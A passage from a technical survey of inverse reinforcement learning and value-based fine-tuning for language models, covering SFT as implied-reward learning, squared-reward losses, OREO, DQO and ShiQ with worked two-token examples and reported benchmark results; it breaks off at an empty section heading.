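For text, the objective simplifies. Put r = Q − V(s') into it, leave out ψ, and add up over one demonstration:

Σₜ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀) = Σₜ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) ] = Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Both sides subtract the value of every state before the end, including the prompt, and a finished response has a value of zero. This leaves the log-likelihood of the demonstration, so maximising this objective is SFT. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proved this equivalence for language models with γ = 1.

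The cancellation appeared earlier in the offline loss of Garg and colleagues, which is the sum of the SFT loss, −(Q − V), and a multiple of the squared reward. They note that conservative Q-learning minimises the same sum when all rewards are zero, which is consistent with the earlier result about the supervised term in the ILQL loss.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also derives SFT as a special case, with a KL penalty towards the base model instead of the entropy bonus. The paper attributes the result to choosing total variation as the distance between the policy and the demonstrations. In the IQ-Learn paper, however, total variation comes with a hard limit on the size of the rewards. The SFT loss has no such limit, so it is more accurate to describe SFT as the case where the reward is unrestrained.

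### Adding the squared reward

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the restraint back. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, start by matching distributions. They minimise a divergence between the state-token pairs that the policy produces and those in the demonstrations, minus λ times the policy's entropy. A divergence of this type can be rewritten as a maximum over test functions, and the negative of the test function plays the part of a reward. The best policy for that reward is again the soft-optimal one. After the same cancellation of values as before, the quantity to minimise is

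E[ f*(−r) + r − λ log π(a|s) ],

where the average covers demonstrated tokens and f* is a function that depends on the divergence. For the χ² divergence, f*(−r) + r equals r²/4. Dividing by λ, measuring values in units of λ and absorbing the factor of 4 gives the loss for one token:

L = − log π(a|s) + λ ( V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s') )².

Here λ weights the extra term, and setting it to 0 gives SFT. It is unrelated to the λ in PPO's advantages. The method treats the model's logits as Q-values and computes V(s) as their log-sum-exp, so it needs no critic. Since log π = Q − V, the bracket equals Q(s,a) − γV(s'), which is the token reward implied by the model. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the model to copy the demonstrations while keeping their implied rewards small.

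Path consistency learning squares almost the same expression, but with the known reward subtracted. Here the reward is unknown, and the squared term pulls it towards zero on every demonstrated token.

### What the term does to the two-token example

Suppose "ab" is the only demonstration and γ = 1. Let p₁ be the probability of opening with "a" and p₂ the probability of then writing "b". SFT pushes both towards 1. For any p₁ and p₂, both squared terms vanish if

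V(after a) = −log p₂ and V(prompt) = −log p₁ − log p₂.

The model can reach these values by adding a constant to all the logits in a state, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If both probabilities are 0.9, V(after a) is 0.105 and V(prompt) is 0.211. The demonstrated tokens then have implied rewards of 0, and a second "a" has an implied reward of −2.20. With a perfect fit, both values fall to zero. When the logits are stored in a table, the term therefore sets only their level and doesn't change SFT's optimal policy. It can't determine V(after b), because no demonstration starts with "b", so the implied reward for opening with "b" remains arbitrary.

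The policy does change if a prompt has several responses with unequal frequencies. Suppose three demonstrations in four are "ab" and the fourth is "aa". The SFT policy generates "b" after "a" with probability 0.75, but with λ = 1 the loss is smallest at 0.60. No single V(after a) can make both implied rewards zero unless the two tokens are equally likely, so the term moves their probabilities closer together. It adds no probability to an opening "b", which never occurs in the data, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus would.

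When each prompt has one response, a tabular model would have the same exact optimum as under SFT. Any gain therefore has to come from stopping training before a perfect fit, or from a network sharing parameters between similar texts. The example suggests that outputs should become more varied while staying within the range of the demonstrations, but only experiments can show how much more varied.

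### Experiments with T5 and PaLM 2

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and on XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries. They measured diversity by Self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's outputs share fewer word sequences with each other. Compared with SFT, the new loss improved task scores slightly and diversity more. Adding an entropy bonus directly to SFT did worse. Accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as the bonus grew, and the larger models' summaries collapsed at a weight of 0.1.

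The benefit was clearest with little data. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, SFT overfit and its scores declined as training went on, while the model trained with the squared term showed no such decline. An entropy bonus did not prevent the overfitting.

GAIL, the adversarial baseline, had to start from a T5 model already trained by SFT, and on XSUM it also needed an SFT loss during training. A language model can end its response at any point, so if the discriminator gives negative rewards, the policy learns to stop immediately. With positive rewards, it often ran to the maximum length. GAIL was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

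The PaLM 2 experiments used Gecko, a small version of the model, on GSM8K, TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) and WMT22, an English-to-German translation set with 285 million examples. The squared term improved the best scores on all three, and the advantage appeared at low sampling temperatures. At lower accuracy, SFT sometimes achieved an equally good trade-off between quality and diversity.

On the translation test set, SFT scored 32.34 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation. λ = 0.5, which did best on the development set, scored 34.63. Every λ tested from 0.05 to 1 beat SFT, with scores between 33.69 and 35.68, so the exact weight matters less than having the term. Two further runs with λ = 0 give a rough idea of the noise. They mixed in some of the model's own samples, but those samples enter only the squared term, which λ = 0 removes, so both runs were essentially SFT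 again. They scored 32.77 and 32.31, so a gain of about two points is well outside that range.

Wulfmeier and colleagues left open whether the gains help later training. Wang and colleagues tested a related loss with a squared implied reward, also derived from a χ² divergence, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It produced slightly weaker models than SFT on AlpacaEval 2, but the order reversed after a further round of DPO. Length-adjusted win rates were then 20.1% with the related loss and 19.4% with SFT for Llama 3, and 23.1% and 21.5% for Mistral. These improvements are small.

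### Offline and online variants

The loss needs only the demonstrations. An online variant also applies the squared term to the model's own samples, which exposes the model to mistakes. For the smallest T5 on GSM8K, the online variant barely changed accuracy but made outputs considerably more diverse.

Sampling makes online training much slower than SFT. On the 3-billion-parameter T5, an SFT update took 1,031 milliseconds and an update with the squared term took 1,355. Generating a batch of samples added another 1,823 milliseconds, so an online step took about three times as long as an SFT step. On the smallest model, the offline method took 4% longer than SFT.

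Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the small gain in accuracy with a toy maze in which the agent sometimes slips. When the agent could return to its path after a slip, online training raised the success rate by more than 11% over offline training. When it couldn't, the two were statistically indistinguishable. Text generation resembles the second case, since a model can write a correction but can't delete a token. SequenceMatch, Cundy and Ermon's earlier use of IQ-Learn for text, did give the model a special token for deleting its last choice, and it depends on online samples.

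### How good are the extracted rewards?

If the model implies a reward, we can compute that reward and check it. Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the implied rewards over each response the model generated for the validation prompts, then measured the rank correlation between these totals and the task's own score. They used the online variant because it gave the most consistent results.

| Task and score | With the squared term | SFT |
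|---|---|---|
| TLDR, word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy without calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

With γ = 1, the implied rewards of a response telescope to V(prompt) + log π(response). As in DPO, V(prompt) cancels between responses to the same prompt, so the extracted reward ranks them exactly as the model's log-likelihood does, and SFT also provides such a ranking. V(prompt) affects only comparisons between prompts. SFT leaves it arbitrary, while the squared term trains it. Because the correlations pool all the prompts, part of the large improvement may come from learning which prompts are easy. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt would show whether it does.

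### Training on the recovered rewards

Li and colleagues went further and trained a model on rewards recovered from SFT. They reason that log π_SFT(a|s), like the log-ratio of an exactly fitted DPO model, is the implied reward shaped by the soft values, so it can serve as a token reward without any value estimates.

Used alone, it fails. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token costs something and the model learns to write short responses. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

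r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

Dense-Path REINFORCE samples responses from the SFT model and weights each token's gradient by the sum of r̂ from that token onward. It uses the same 100,000 prompts as SFT and no new demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's.

| Model | Token rewards | Same total, given at the end | Token rewards without the checkpoint |
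|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

On two other sets of prompts, the full method won between 55.2% and 66.8% of comparisons. Scores on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5.

The theory of inverse reinforcement learning doesn't explain the gain. The recovered reward is defined so that, with the entropy bonus, the SFT model is already the best policy, and exact training on it would change nothing. The improvement must come from the method's departures from the theory, chiefly subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability. This value differs between responses, so subtracting it changes the optimum. The new reward is highest for responses whose probability grew most during the second half of SFT, and training continues this shift on the model's own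 text. A checkpoint near the middle of SFT worked best. On one benchmark, the method beat SFT at every sampling temperature tested, which suggests that it does more than make the model more confident.

The versions with token-level rewards and with a reward at the end differ only in whether a token's weight includes the rewards of earlier tokens. Those rewards depend only on the state, so they cancel on average, and the expected gradient is the same apart from normalisation and clipping. Token-level placement reduces noise here, which apparently determined whether the method succeeded with Mistral.

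Li and colleagues give two guarantees, but both are weak. The first bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty ψ, which SFT lacks. Under the second, the gain in true reward is at least the gain in r̂ minus twice the response length times the largest error on any token. At their limit of 1,024 tokens, the subtracted term is 2,048 times the largest error.

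Later work has tended to learn an explicit reward instead. *rePIRL* (2026) trains a reward model for reasoning from expert solutions alone and reports better results than existing process reward models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, fit a small classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's responses using features of the whole response, such as length, topic and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. For a 3-billion-parameter model, SFT won 79.0% of comparisons with the original model, and training on the classifier's score afterwards raised this to 85.8%. Training directly on the average of the two ratings lowered it to 73.8%, so the demonstrations contributed something that the ratings lacked. But this reward is a single number per response, so it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens.

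### Supervised Optimism Correction

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, also treat logits as Q-values, to improve beam search. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step, ranked by total log-probability, and returns the best one. They use the telescoping sum again to argue that, if all intermediate rewards are zero, the total log-probability up to some token is Q for that token minus V(prompt). A partial response with an overestimated Q will then push better ones out of the beam, especially in states that training covered poorly.

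The method, SOC, adds a second loss during SFT,

L_V = − log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) = −V(s),

averaged over states in the demonstrations and multiplied by a small weight. It is meant to raise the value of demonstrated states above that of unfamiliar ones.

Raising all the logits in a state equally raises V(s) but doesn't change the log-probabilities that beam search uses for ranking. L_V affects beam search because its gradient raises each logit in proportion to its probability, which makes confident predictions more confident. For example, if "b" has a probability of 0.9 after "a", the SFT gradient widens the gap between its logit and the other token's at a rate of 0.2, and L_V with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.08. The combined loss has no minimum, because the model can always lower it by raising all the logits, so the outcome depends on when training stops.

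The paper's theorem, which states that L_V brings the values of neighbouring states closer together, doesn't apply to this loss. Its proof minimises −log V(s) instead of −V(s) and treats each value as a free parameter. With −V(s), the same calculation raises every value by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

The experiments compare beam search, with five partial responses, to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token each time. These are the accuracies for two Qwen 2.5 models trained on 10,300 worked solutions:

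| Model and test | SFT, beam | SOC, beam | SFT, greedy | SOC, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 54.7 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| 7B, GaoKao | 28.6 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 79.2 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| 3B, GaoKao | 34.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 |

SOC improved beam search in all 18 comparisons in the paper, once by 33.2 points. In that case, however, beam search had been far less accurate than greedy decoding before SOC, and SOC with beam search scored only 0.6 points above greedy SFT. The two MATH-500 gains are larger, at 4.4 and 4.8 points, though with 500 problems each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. Under greedy decoding, SOC lowered accuracy in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

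Overestimated Q-values may not be the main reason beam search failed. The score in the paper's algorithm isn't divided by length, so it favours short responses. Li and colleagues ran into the same bias when they used raw log-probabilities as rewards.

### Are SFT logits already Q-values?

Several papers conclude that next-token prediction already learns a Q-function. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes that the trained logits "are inherently the soft Q-functions" of an inverse reinforcement learning problem, and recovers a reward from them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar result and states its assumptions, including that the training text is close to optimal.

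In one sense the claim is true of any logits. Every Q has a matching reward, so even a randomly initialised network outputs the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. The identity doesn't establish whether that reward has anything to do with the task.

The logits also leave the values partly undetermined. Add a number C(s) to every logit in state s. The probabilities and the SFT loss stay the same, but V(s) rises by C(s) and the implied reward becomes

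r(s,a) + C(s) − C(s').

In the two-token example, adding 5 to both logits after "a" lowers the implied reward for opening with "a" by 5 and raises both rewards at the next token by 5. This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the policy and the advantages unchanged. SFT logits therefore contain soft advantages for the implied reward. They don't show whether one state is better than another, or which token in a response should be credited, unless a training loss fixes the offset, as the squared term does for demonstrated states.

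Wang and colleagues acknowledge the offset and assume that it varies less between states than the values do. To support this, they computed the log-sum-exp of the logits after each step of solutions to 500 mathematics problems and compared the rankings across models. Four models fine-tuned from the same base on different quarters of a dataset agreed almost perfectly, and agreement with models trained differently was weaker but still positive. Wang and colleagues call this evidence indirect. Models with a common base would share its offsets, so their rankings could agree even if the log-sum-exp were unrelated to success. In this comparison, they did not check the log-sum-exp against how often the model went on to solve the problem.

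## Training a policy and a value network to agree

When the data includes rewards, the consistency equation can train a model on both good and bad responses. OREO (Offline REasoning Optimization) does this most directly, by training a language model and a separate value network on a fixed set of graded responses until the two satisfy the equation. The idea comes from Nachum and colleagues' path consistency learning (PCL).

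### Path consistency learning

The consistency equation describes a single token. Adding it up over consecutive tokens cancels the values in between, so for any stretch of text from state sᵢ to state sⱼ,

V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ) = Σₜ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ], with t running from i to j − 1.

PCL minimises the square of the gap between the two sides. If the reward over a stretch of tokens is higher than the values and log-ratios imply, a gradient step raises the probability of every token in the stretch, raises the value at its start and lowers the value at its end.

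Ordinary Q-learning can't safely use several recorded rewards at once in this way. In the two-token example, "aa" earns 0, and a target built from that reward would wrongly lower the value of the prompt. In PCL the log-ratios offset the low reward, because the optimal policy also makes "aa" less likely than the reference policy does. Nachum and colleagues could therefore replay old data without the importance weights that most multi-step off-policy methods need, which multiply each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the behaviour policy.

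The PCL experiments used small recurrent networks that learned to copy, reverse and add strings of symbols. PCL matched or beat an actor-critic method and a Q-learning method, and its lead was clearest on the harder tasks. Adding ten expert runs to the replay data improved results considerably. However, every iteration used fresh samples from the current policy, so these experiments don't show how PCL performs when trained only on a fixed dataset.

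### Consistency implies optimality

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) bases OREO on two theorems adapted from the PCL paper: the optimal policy and its soft value satisfy the consistency equation, and no other pair satisfies it for all states and tokens.

The original proof of the converse relies on a discount factor below 1. Responses have a maximum length, so for text one can instead work backwards from the end. Take a state whose next states all have the correct value, as is true one token before the end, where every next value is zero. Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s') is correct for every token, and the equation gives

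π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ).

The probabilities on the left sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so exp(V(s)/β) must equal Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β). This makes V(s) the soft value and π(·|s) the optimal policy. The same argument applies one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt.

The proof sums over the whole vocabulary, so it fails at any state where the equation holds for only some of the tokens. It also needs the value of a finished response to be zero. If a network could assign finished responses different values, those values would act as extra rewards.

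### OREO's losses

Write ρₜ for log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ), Rₜ for the sum of rewards from token t to the end, and T for the number of tokens. OREO applies the summed equation from each token to the end of the response. The value network minimises

L_V = (1/T) Σₜ ( V(sₜ) − Rₜ + β Σᵢ≥ₜ ρᵢ )²,

and the language model minimises

L_π = (1/T) Σₜ ( V(sₜ) − Rₜ + βρₜ + sg[ β Σᵢ>ₜ ρᵢ ] )² + α L_reg.

The brackets in the two losses contain the same number, the consistency error at token t, but each loss trains only its own network. Because of the stop-gradient, sg, the error at token t changes only the probability of token t. Without it, the last token of a thousand-token response would receive gradients from a thousand squared errors and the first token from only one.

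L_reg is the average KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, computed over the whole vocabulary at each recorded state. Wang and colleagues add it for stability. It also shifts the exact minimum slightly towards the reference policy, because its gradient isn't zero at the optimum.

OREO's policy update is closely related to PPO's. With its sign reversed, the consistency error is Rₜ − β Σᵢ≥ₜ ρᵢ − V(sₜ), which is PPO's advantage estimate when λ = 1 and the reward includes the KL penalty. OREO's squared term would give an ordinary policy gradient with a critic if the samples were fresh. On recorded text, it still uses these advantage estimates as weights but omits PPO's probability ratios.

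The value network's training target doesn't include the network's own changing estimates, so it needs no target network. While the policy is still close to the reference, the log-ratios between them are near zero, so V learns the average recorded return. V approaches the optimal soft value only as the policy changes.

Wang and colleagues also tried two variants. In step-level OREO, an action is a whole reasoning step, so the errors apply only at step boundaries. In response-level OREO, the policy loss uses only the error at the prompt and trains all the log-ratios in that error together.

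### One update on the two-token example

In this example, training starts from the uniform reference policy, with β = 1 and all values at zero, and uses the response "ab", which earns a reward of 1. All log-ratios are zero, so the consistency error is 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 at both tokens. With a learning rate of 0.1 and tables in place of the networks, the first update raises V(prompt) and V(after a) to 0.1. The probability of opening with "a" rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and so does the probability of then choosing "b". L_reg has no effect yet because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

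The reward reaches the first token on the first pass, whereas one-step TD learning needed a second pass. Without the stop-gradient, the second token's gradient would have been twice as large, and its probability would have risen to 0.550.

The next training example is "aa", which receives no reward. The error is 0.1 + 0.049 − 0.051 = 0.098 at the first token and 0.1 − 0.051 = 0.049 at the second, so training makes both tokens less likely. If "aa" had come first, when all values were zero, it would not have changed the model, because OREO learns from failures only once the value network predicts some success.

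The blame is also misplaced at this point, since opening with "a" was right. Once the value network has learned to predict the reference policy's average returns, "aa" gives errors of 0.25 at the first token and 0.5 at the second, so the mistaken second token gets more of the blame.

### Results on mathematics and household tasks

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH. They sampled 10 responses per problem for the smaller model and 16 for the larger, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. For the ALFWorld household tasks, they trained MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model, on five attempts per training task. They set OREO's β to 0.03 and α to 0.01.

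Rejection sampling in the table is filtered SFT, which trains only on the successful responses. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
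| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

OREO did best in every column. On mathematics, it beat rejection sampling by a consistent but modest 2.0 to 2.4 points. The largest gap, 10.4 points, is in the unseen ALFWorld rooms, but that test has only 134 tasks. OREO also trained for three epochs on ALFWorld, while rejection sampling and DPO trained for one, so some of the gap could come from the extra training.

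The comparison leaves out online methods. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Shao and colleagues gained roughly twice as many points on both tests with GRPO, but GRPO sampled far more text, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Evidence that token-level errors matter is mixed. In the published version of their paper, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025) report that response-level OREO scored 74.5% on GSM8K with the smaller model, 2.8 points below token-level OREO, but both scored 52.5% on MATH. Step-level OREO did about as well as token-level OREO, and slightly better on GSM8K.

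### Using the value network for search

The value network can also guide generation. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues used beam search over whole steps. They sampled B next steps for each of B partial solutions and kept the B results with the highest V, rather than the highest log-probability. With B = 7, the relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding was 11.4% on GSM8K (about 9 points) and 17.9% on 500 MATH problems. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, however, because the search generates 49 candidate steps for every step it advances. On ALFWorld, where the agent can't undo an action, they sampled several actions and took the one with the highest value. Success rates rose quickly with the number of samples and levelled off at about five.

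If the consistency equation held, the value network would add little information, because the change in V over a reasoning step would equal β times the sum of the log-ratios. In practice, the two differ. After one incorrect sum in a GSM8K solution, V fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the log-ratios changed much less. In a harder MATH example, V favoured the correct step but the log-ratios did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network's task is easier because it reads the text after a token has been added, whereas the policy must score all possible tokens from one hidden state.

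Another possible explanation is the small β. To match a fall of 0.431 at β = 0.03, the policy would have to make the incorrect step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference policy does. A short fine-tuning run is unlikely to change probabilities that much. The theorem describes training that has run to convergence, and OREO stops before that point.

### Direct Q-function Optimization

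Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, reached nearly the same losses from soft actor-critic, a method that normally trains a policy, a Q-network and a value network. Their method, DQO, removes the Q-network by setting

Q(s,a) = V(s) + β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

The language model thus represents how Q varies between tokens, while a separate network still estimates V. Training fits the resulting Q to r(s,a) + V(s'), and the difference between the two is the one-step consistency error.

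DQO can replace V(s') with a mixture of recorded returns and value estimates, controlled by a parameter λ, as in PPO. At λ = 1, it uses the full recorded return, and its losses become the same as OREO's, except that DQO has no L_reg and multiplies the losses for each response by an importance weight. This weight is the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy, capped at e.

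Ji and colleagues tested Gemma 7B and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they had first trained on long solutions from a stronger model. They sampled 20 responses per problem. DRO, in the table, is a similar method that treats the whole response as one action. The AIME results use sampling, and the others use greedy decoding.

| Method | AIME 2024, Qwen | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Qwen | GSM8K, Gemma | MATH, Gemma |
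|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.3 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 17.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 23.1 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 21.7 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 82.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 23.2 |
| KTO | 15.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 50.5 | 18.6 |
| DRO | 17.0 | 79.9 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| DQO | 25.3 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 24.9 |

DQO's lead over DRO ranges from 0.3 points on MATH with Gemma to 8.3 on AIME with Qwen, so the benefit of token-level values again depends heavily on the setting. DQO also took longer to train, needing about 8 hours on eight GPUs with Gemma, compared with 6 for DRO, 4 for DPO and 1 for rejection sampling.

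Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cut Gemma's accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH. At 0.95, the target depends mostly on value estimates from the next few dozen tokens. DQO therefore works best without bootstrapping, which fits the good results of one-step values in the ILQL experiments.

The importance weights are harder to judge. Ji and colleagues argue that the value loss is correct only for data from the current policy. This is true during training, but at a solution of the consistency equation every token gives the same V(s), so the frequencies in the data no longer matter. Even so, removing the weights from the policy loss lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K to between 56.0% and 58.7%, depending on whether the value loss kept them. The weights may help by limiting how strongly training lowers the probability of wrong responses, since a response counts for less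 as it becomes less likely.

OREO does not use importance sampling. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented DQO on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, DQO scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, 2.2 and 3.1 points below OREO. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), whose name is unrelated to path consistency, likewise cites evidence that importance sampling is often unnecessary for language models.

### The coverage problem

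A dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the states and tokens that the converse theorem requires. Suppose "ab" is the only recorded response in the two-token example. The reference policy satisfies both equations if V is 1 at the prompt and after "a", so the value network can fit the reward without the policy learning anything. A policy that picks "a" and then "b" with probability 0.9 each also satisfies them if V is −0.176 at the prompt and 0.412 after "a". Both policies have zero consistency error, although the reference policy generates "ab" 25% of the time and the other policy 81%.

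In real datasets, most recorded states have only one recorded next token, because even ten sampled solutions to the same problem soon diverge. OREO depends on the value network generalising from similar text to predict how well such a state usually turns out. If the network instead memorised each response's reward, the errors would vanish and the policy would stop improving.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues proved a general version of this for ordinary values in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022). If the data is missing even one state-action pair that the policy would go on to reach, some value function has zero Bellman error on the whole dataset but is wrong by an arbitrary amount. They also compared two ways of evaluating a fixed policy on simulated robots. One minimised the squared Bellman error directly, adjusting the values on both sides of the equation, and the other used a target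 network. On data from a slightly noisy version of the policy for a humanoid robot, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53, compared with 138 for the target-network method. But the direct method's values were off by 69% of the average true value, compared with 3% for the target-network method.

OREO is less exposed to this failure because its targets run to the end of each response, where the reward is known. Its policy can still go wrong on tokens that the data lacks. If V(prompt) is too high by x, the equation still holds on every recorded response if the probability of each recorded first token is exp(−x/β) times what it should be. The lost probability goes to tokens that never appear in the data. At β = 0.03, an overestimate of 0.03 would move 63% of the probability to them. L_reg penalises this directly, which may be why it stabilises training, but it applies only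 at recorded states, not at the states the policy would reach after an unrecorded token.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO has a similar weakness. In their example, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. A policy can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third, which makes its KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. They conjecture that other offline methods that compare responses share this weakness. Online training avoids the problem by measuring the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, provided the learned rewards are bounded.

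DPO can be combined with a KL penalty that uses fresh samples and needs no reward labels for them. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, adding this penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%.

One can also collect new graded responses from the trained model and train again. Wang and colleagues did this for three rounds with OREO on mathematics, and accuracy rose each time, while accuracy with rejection sampling began to level off by the third round. New samples reflect the current policy's behavior, including mistakes that the original data didn't contain. Collecting them gives up part of the convenience of offline training, where one set of generated responses can serve many training runs, as *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* points out.

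## Reading action values from the model's logits

OREO and DQO train a separate network to estimate V. ShiQ (Shifted-Q) needs only the language model, because the logits in each state have one degree of freedom that the policy doesn't use, and ShiQ stores the value there. Clavier and colleagues derived ShiQ by correcting a standard Q-learning loss in three steps.

Let ℓ(s,a) be the logit of token a in state s, and let v(s) = log Σₐ exp ℓ(s,a) be the log-sum-exp of the logits, so log π(a|s) = ℓ(s,a) − v(s). The same quantities for the reference policy are ℓ_ref and v_ref.

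### Why a standard loss fails

The soft Bellman equation from the first section sets Q(s,a) equal to r(s,a) + V(s'). The simplest loss puts the logits in place of Q and squares the gap:

L = Σₜ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + β log Σₐ' π_ref(a'|sₜ₊₁) exp( ℓ(sₜ₊₁,a')/β ) − ℓ(sₜ,aₜ) )²,

where the value after the last token is zero. If this loss were zero on every possible response, the logits would be the optimal Q-values, and π_ref exp(ℓ/β), rescaled, would be the optimal policy.

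Pretrained logits are a bad starting point for Q-values because pretraining fits them to predict the next token, and they have no particular relation to a reward. If they are used as Q-values, the initial policy is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, two tokens with reference probabilities of 60% and 40% would start at 98.9% and 1.1%. Generation would also require running both the reference model and the fine-tuned model.

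Another problem is that pretraining and SFT both leave the offset of the logits in each state arbitrary. A Bellman loss compares values between successive states, so it treats differences in offset as prediction errors.

The loss uses a target from only one token ahead, so each update propagates a final reward back by one token, as in one-step TD learning. A target network would add a third large model and would not speed up this propagation.

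### The three repairs

The first repair is a change of variable. Clavier and colleagues let the logits represent g = Q/β + log π_ref instead of Q, the same convention that Yuan and colleagues use. The Bellman equation becomes

β g(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + β v_g(s'),

where v_g is the log-sum-exp of g. The trained model can now generate text by itself, with the usual sampling software and without β.

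The second repair removes the offsets. Clavier and colleagues test the loss by setting all rewards to zero. The reference policy is then optimal, so training that starts from it should change nothing. Yet with g = ℓ_ref, the error at each token is β( v_ref(s') − v_ref(s) ), which is usually not zero. They correct this with potential-based shaping, using Φ(s) = −β v_ref(s) as the potential. This adds v_ref(s) to every optimal logit in state s, and the equation becomes

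β( ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a) ) = r(s,a) + β( v(s') − v_ref(s') ).

At the optimum, Q(s,a) is β times the change in the token's logit since the start of training, and V(s) is β times the change in the log-sum-exp. All values therefore start at zero, and any offset in the reference logits cancels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later adopted the same test for ReVal in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, where they call it calibrated initialisation.

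For the third repair, replace each logit by log π + v and add up the equation from token t to the end, as in path consistency learning. The intermediate values cancel, which gives the ShiQ loss:

L = Σₜ ( Rₜ − β Σᵢ≥ₜ ρᵢ − β( v(sₜ) − v_ref(sₜ) ) )².

As in OREO's losses, Rₜ is the sum of rewards from token t onward, and ρᵢ is the log-ratio of token i. The final reward is now included in every error from the first update, and the responses can come from any source.

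These are OREO's consistency errors with the value network replaced by β(v − v_ref), which the softmax computes anyway. But ShiQ's gradients flow through all the log-ratios in each error, so ShiQ has the imbalance between early and late tokens that OREO's stop-gradient prevents.

Sharing one network may also reduce accuracy. Clavier and colleagues mention that DRO, which learns a value for each prompt, performed poorly when its policy and value networks shared parameters. In ShiQ, the policy and value share all their parameters. The experiments show that ShiQ can work without a separate value network, but none compares it with a version that has one, so they don't show whether sharing reduces accuracy.

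ShiQ also has OREO's coverage problem. If "ab" is the only recorded response in the two-token example, ShiQ can fit the reward by adding 1/β to all logits at the prompt and after "a", which leaves the policy unchanged.

### ShiQ on the two-token example

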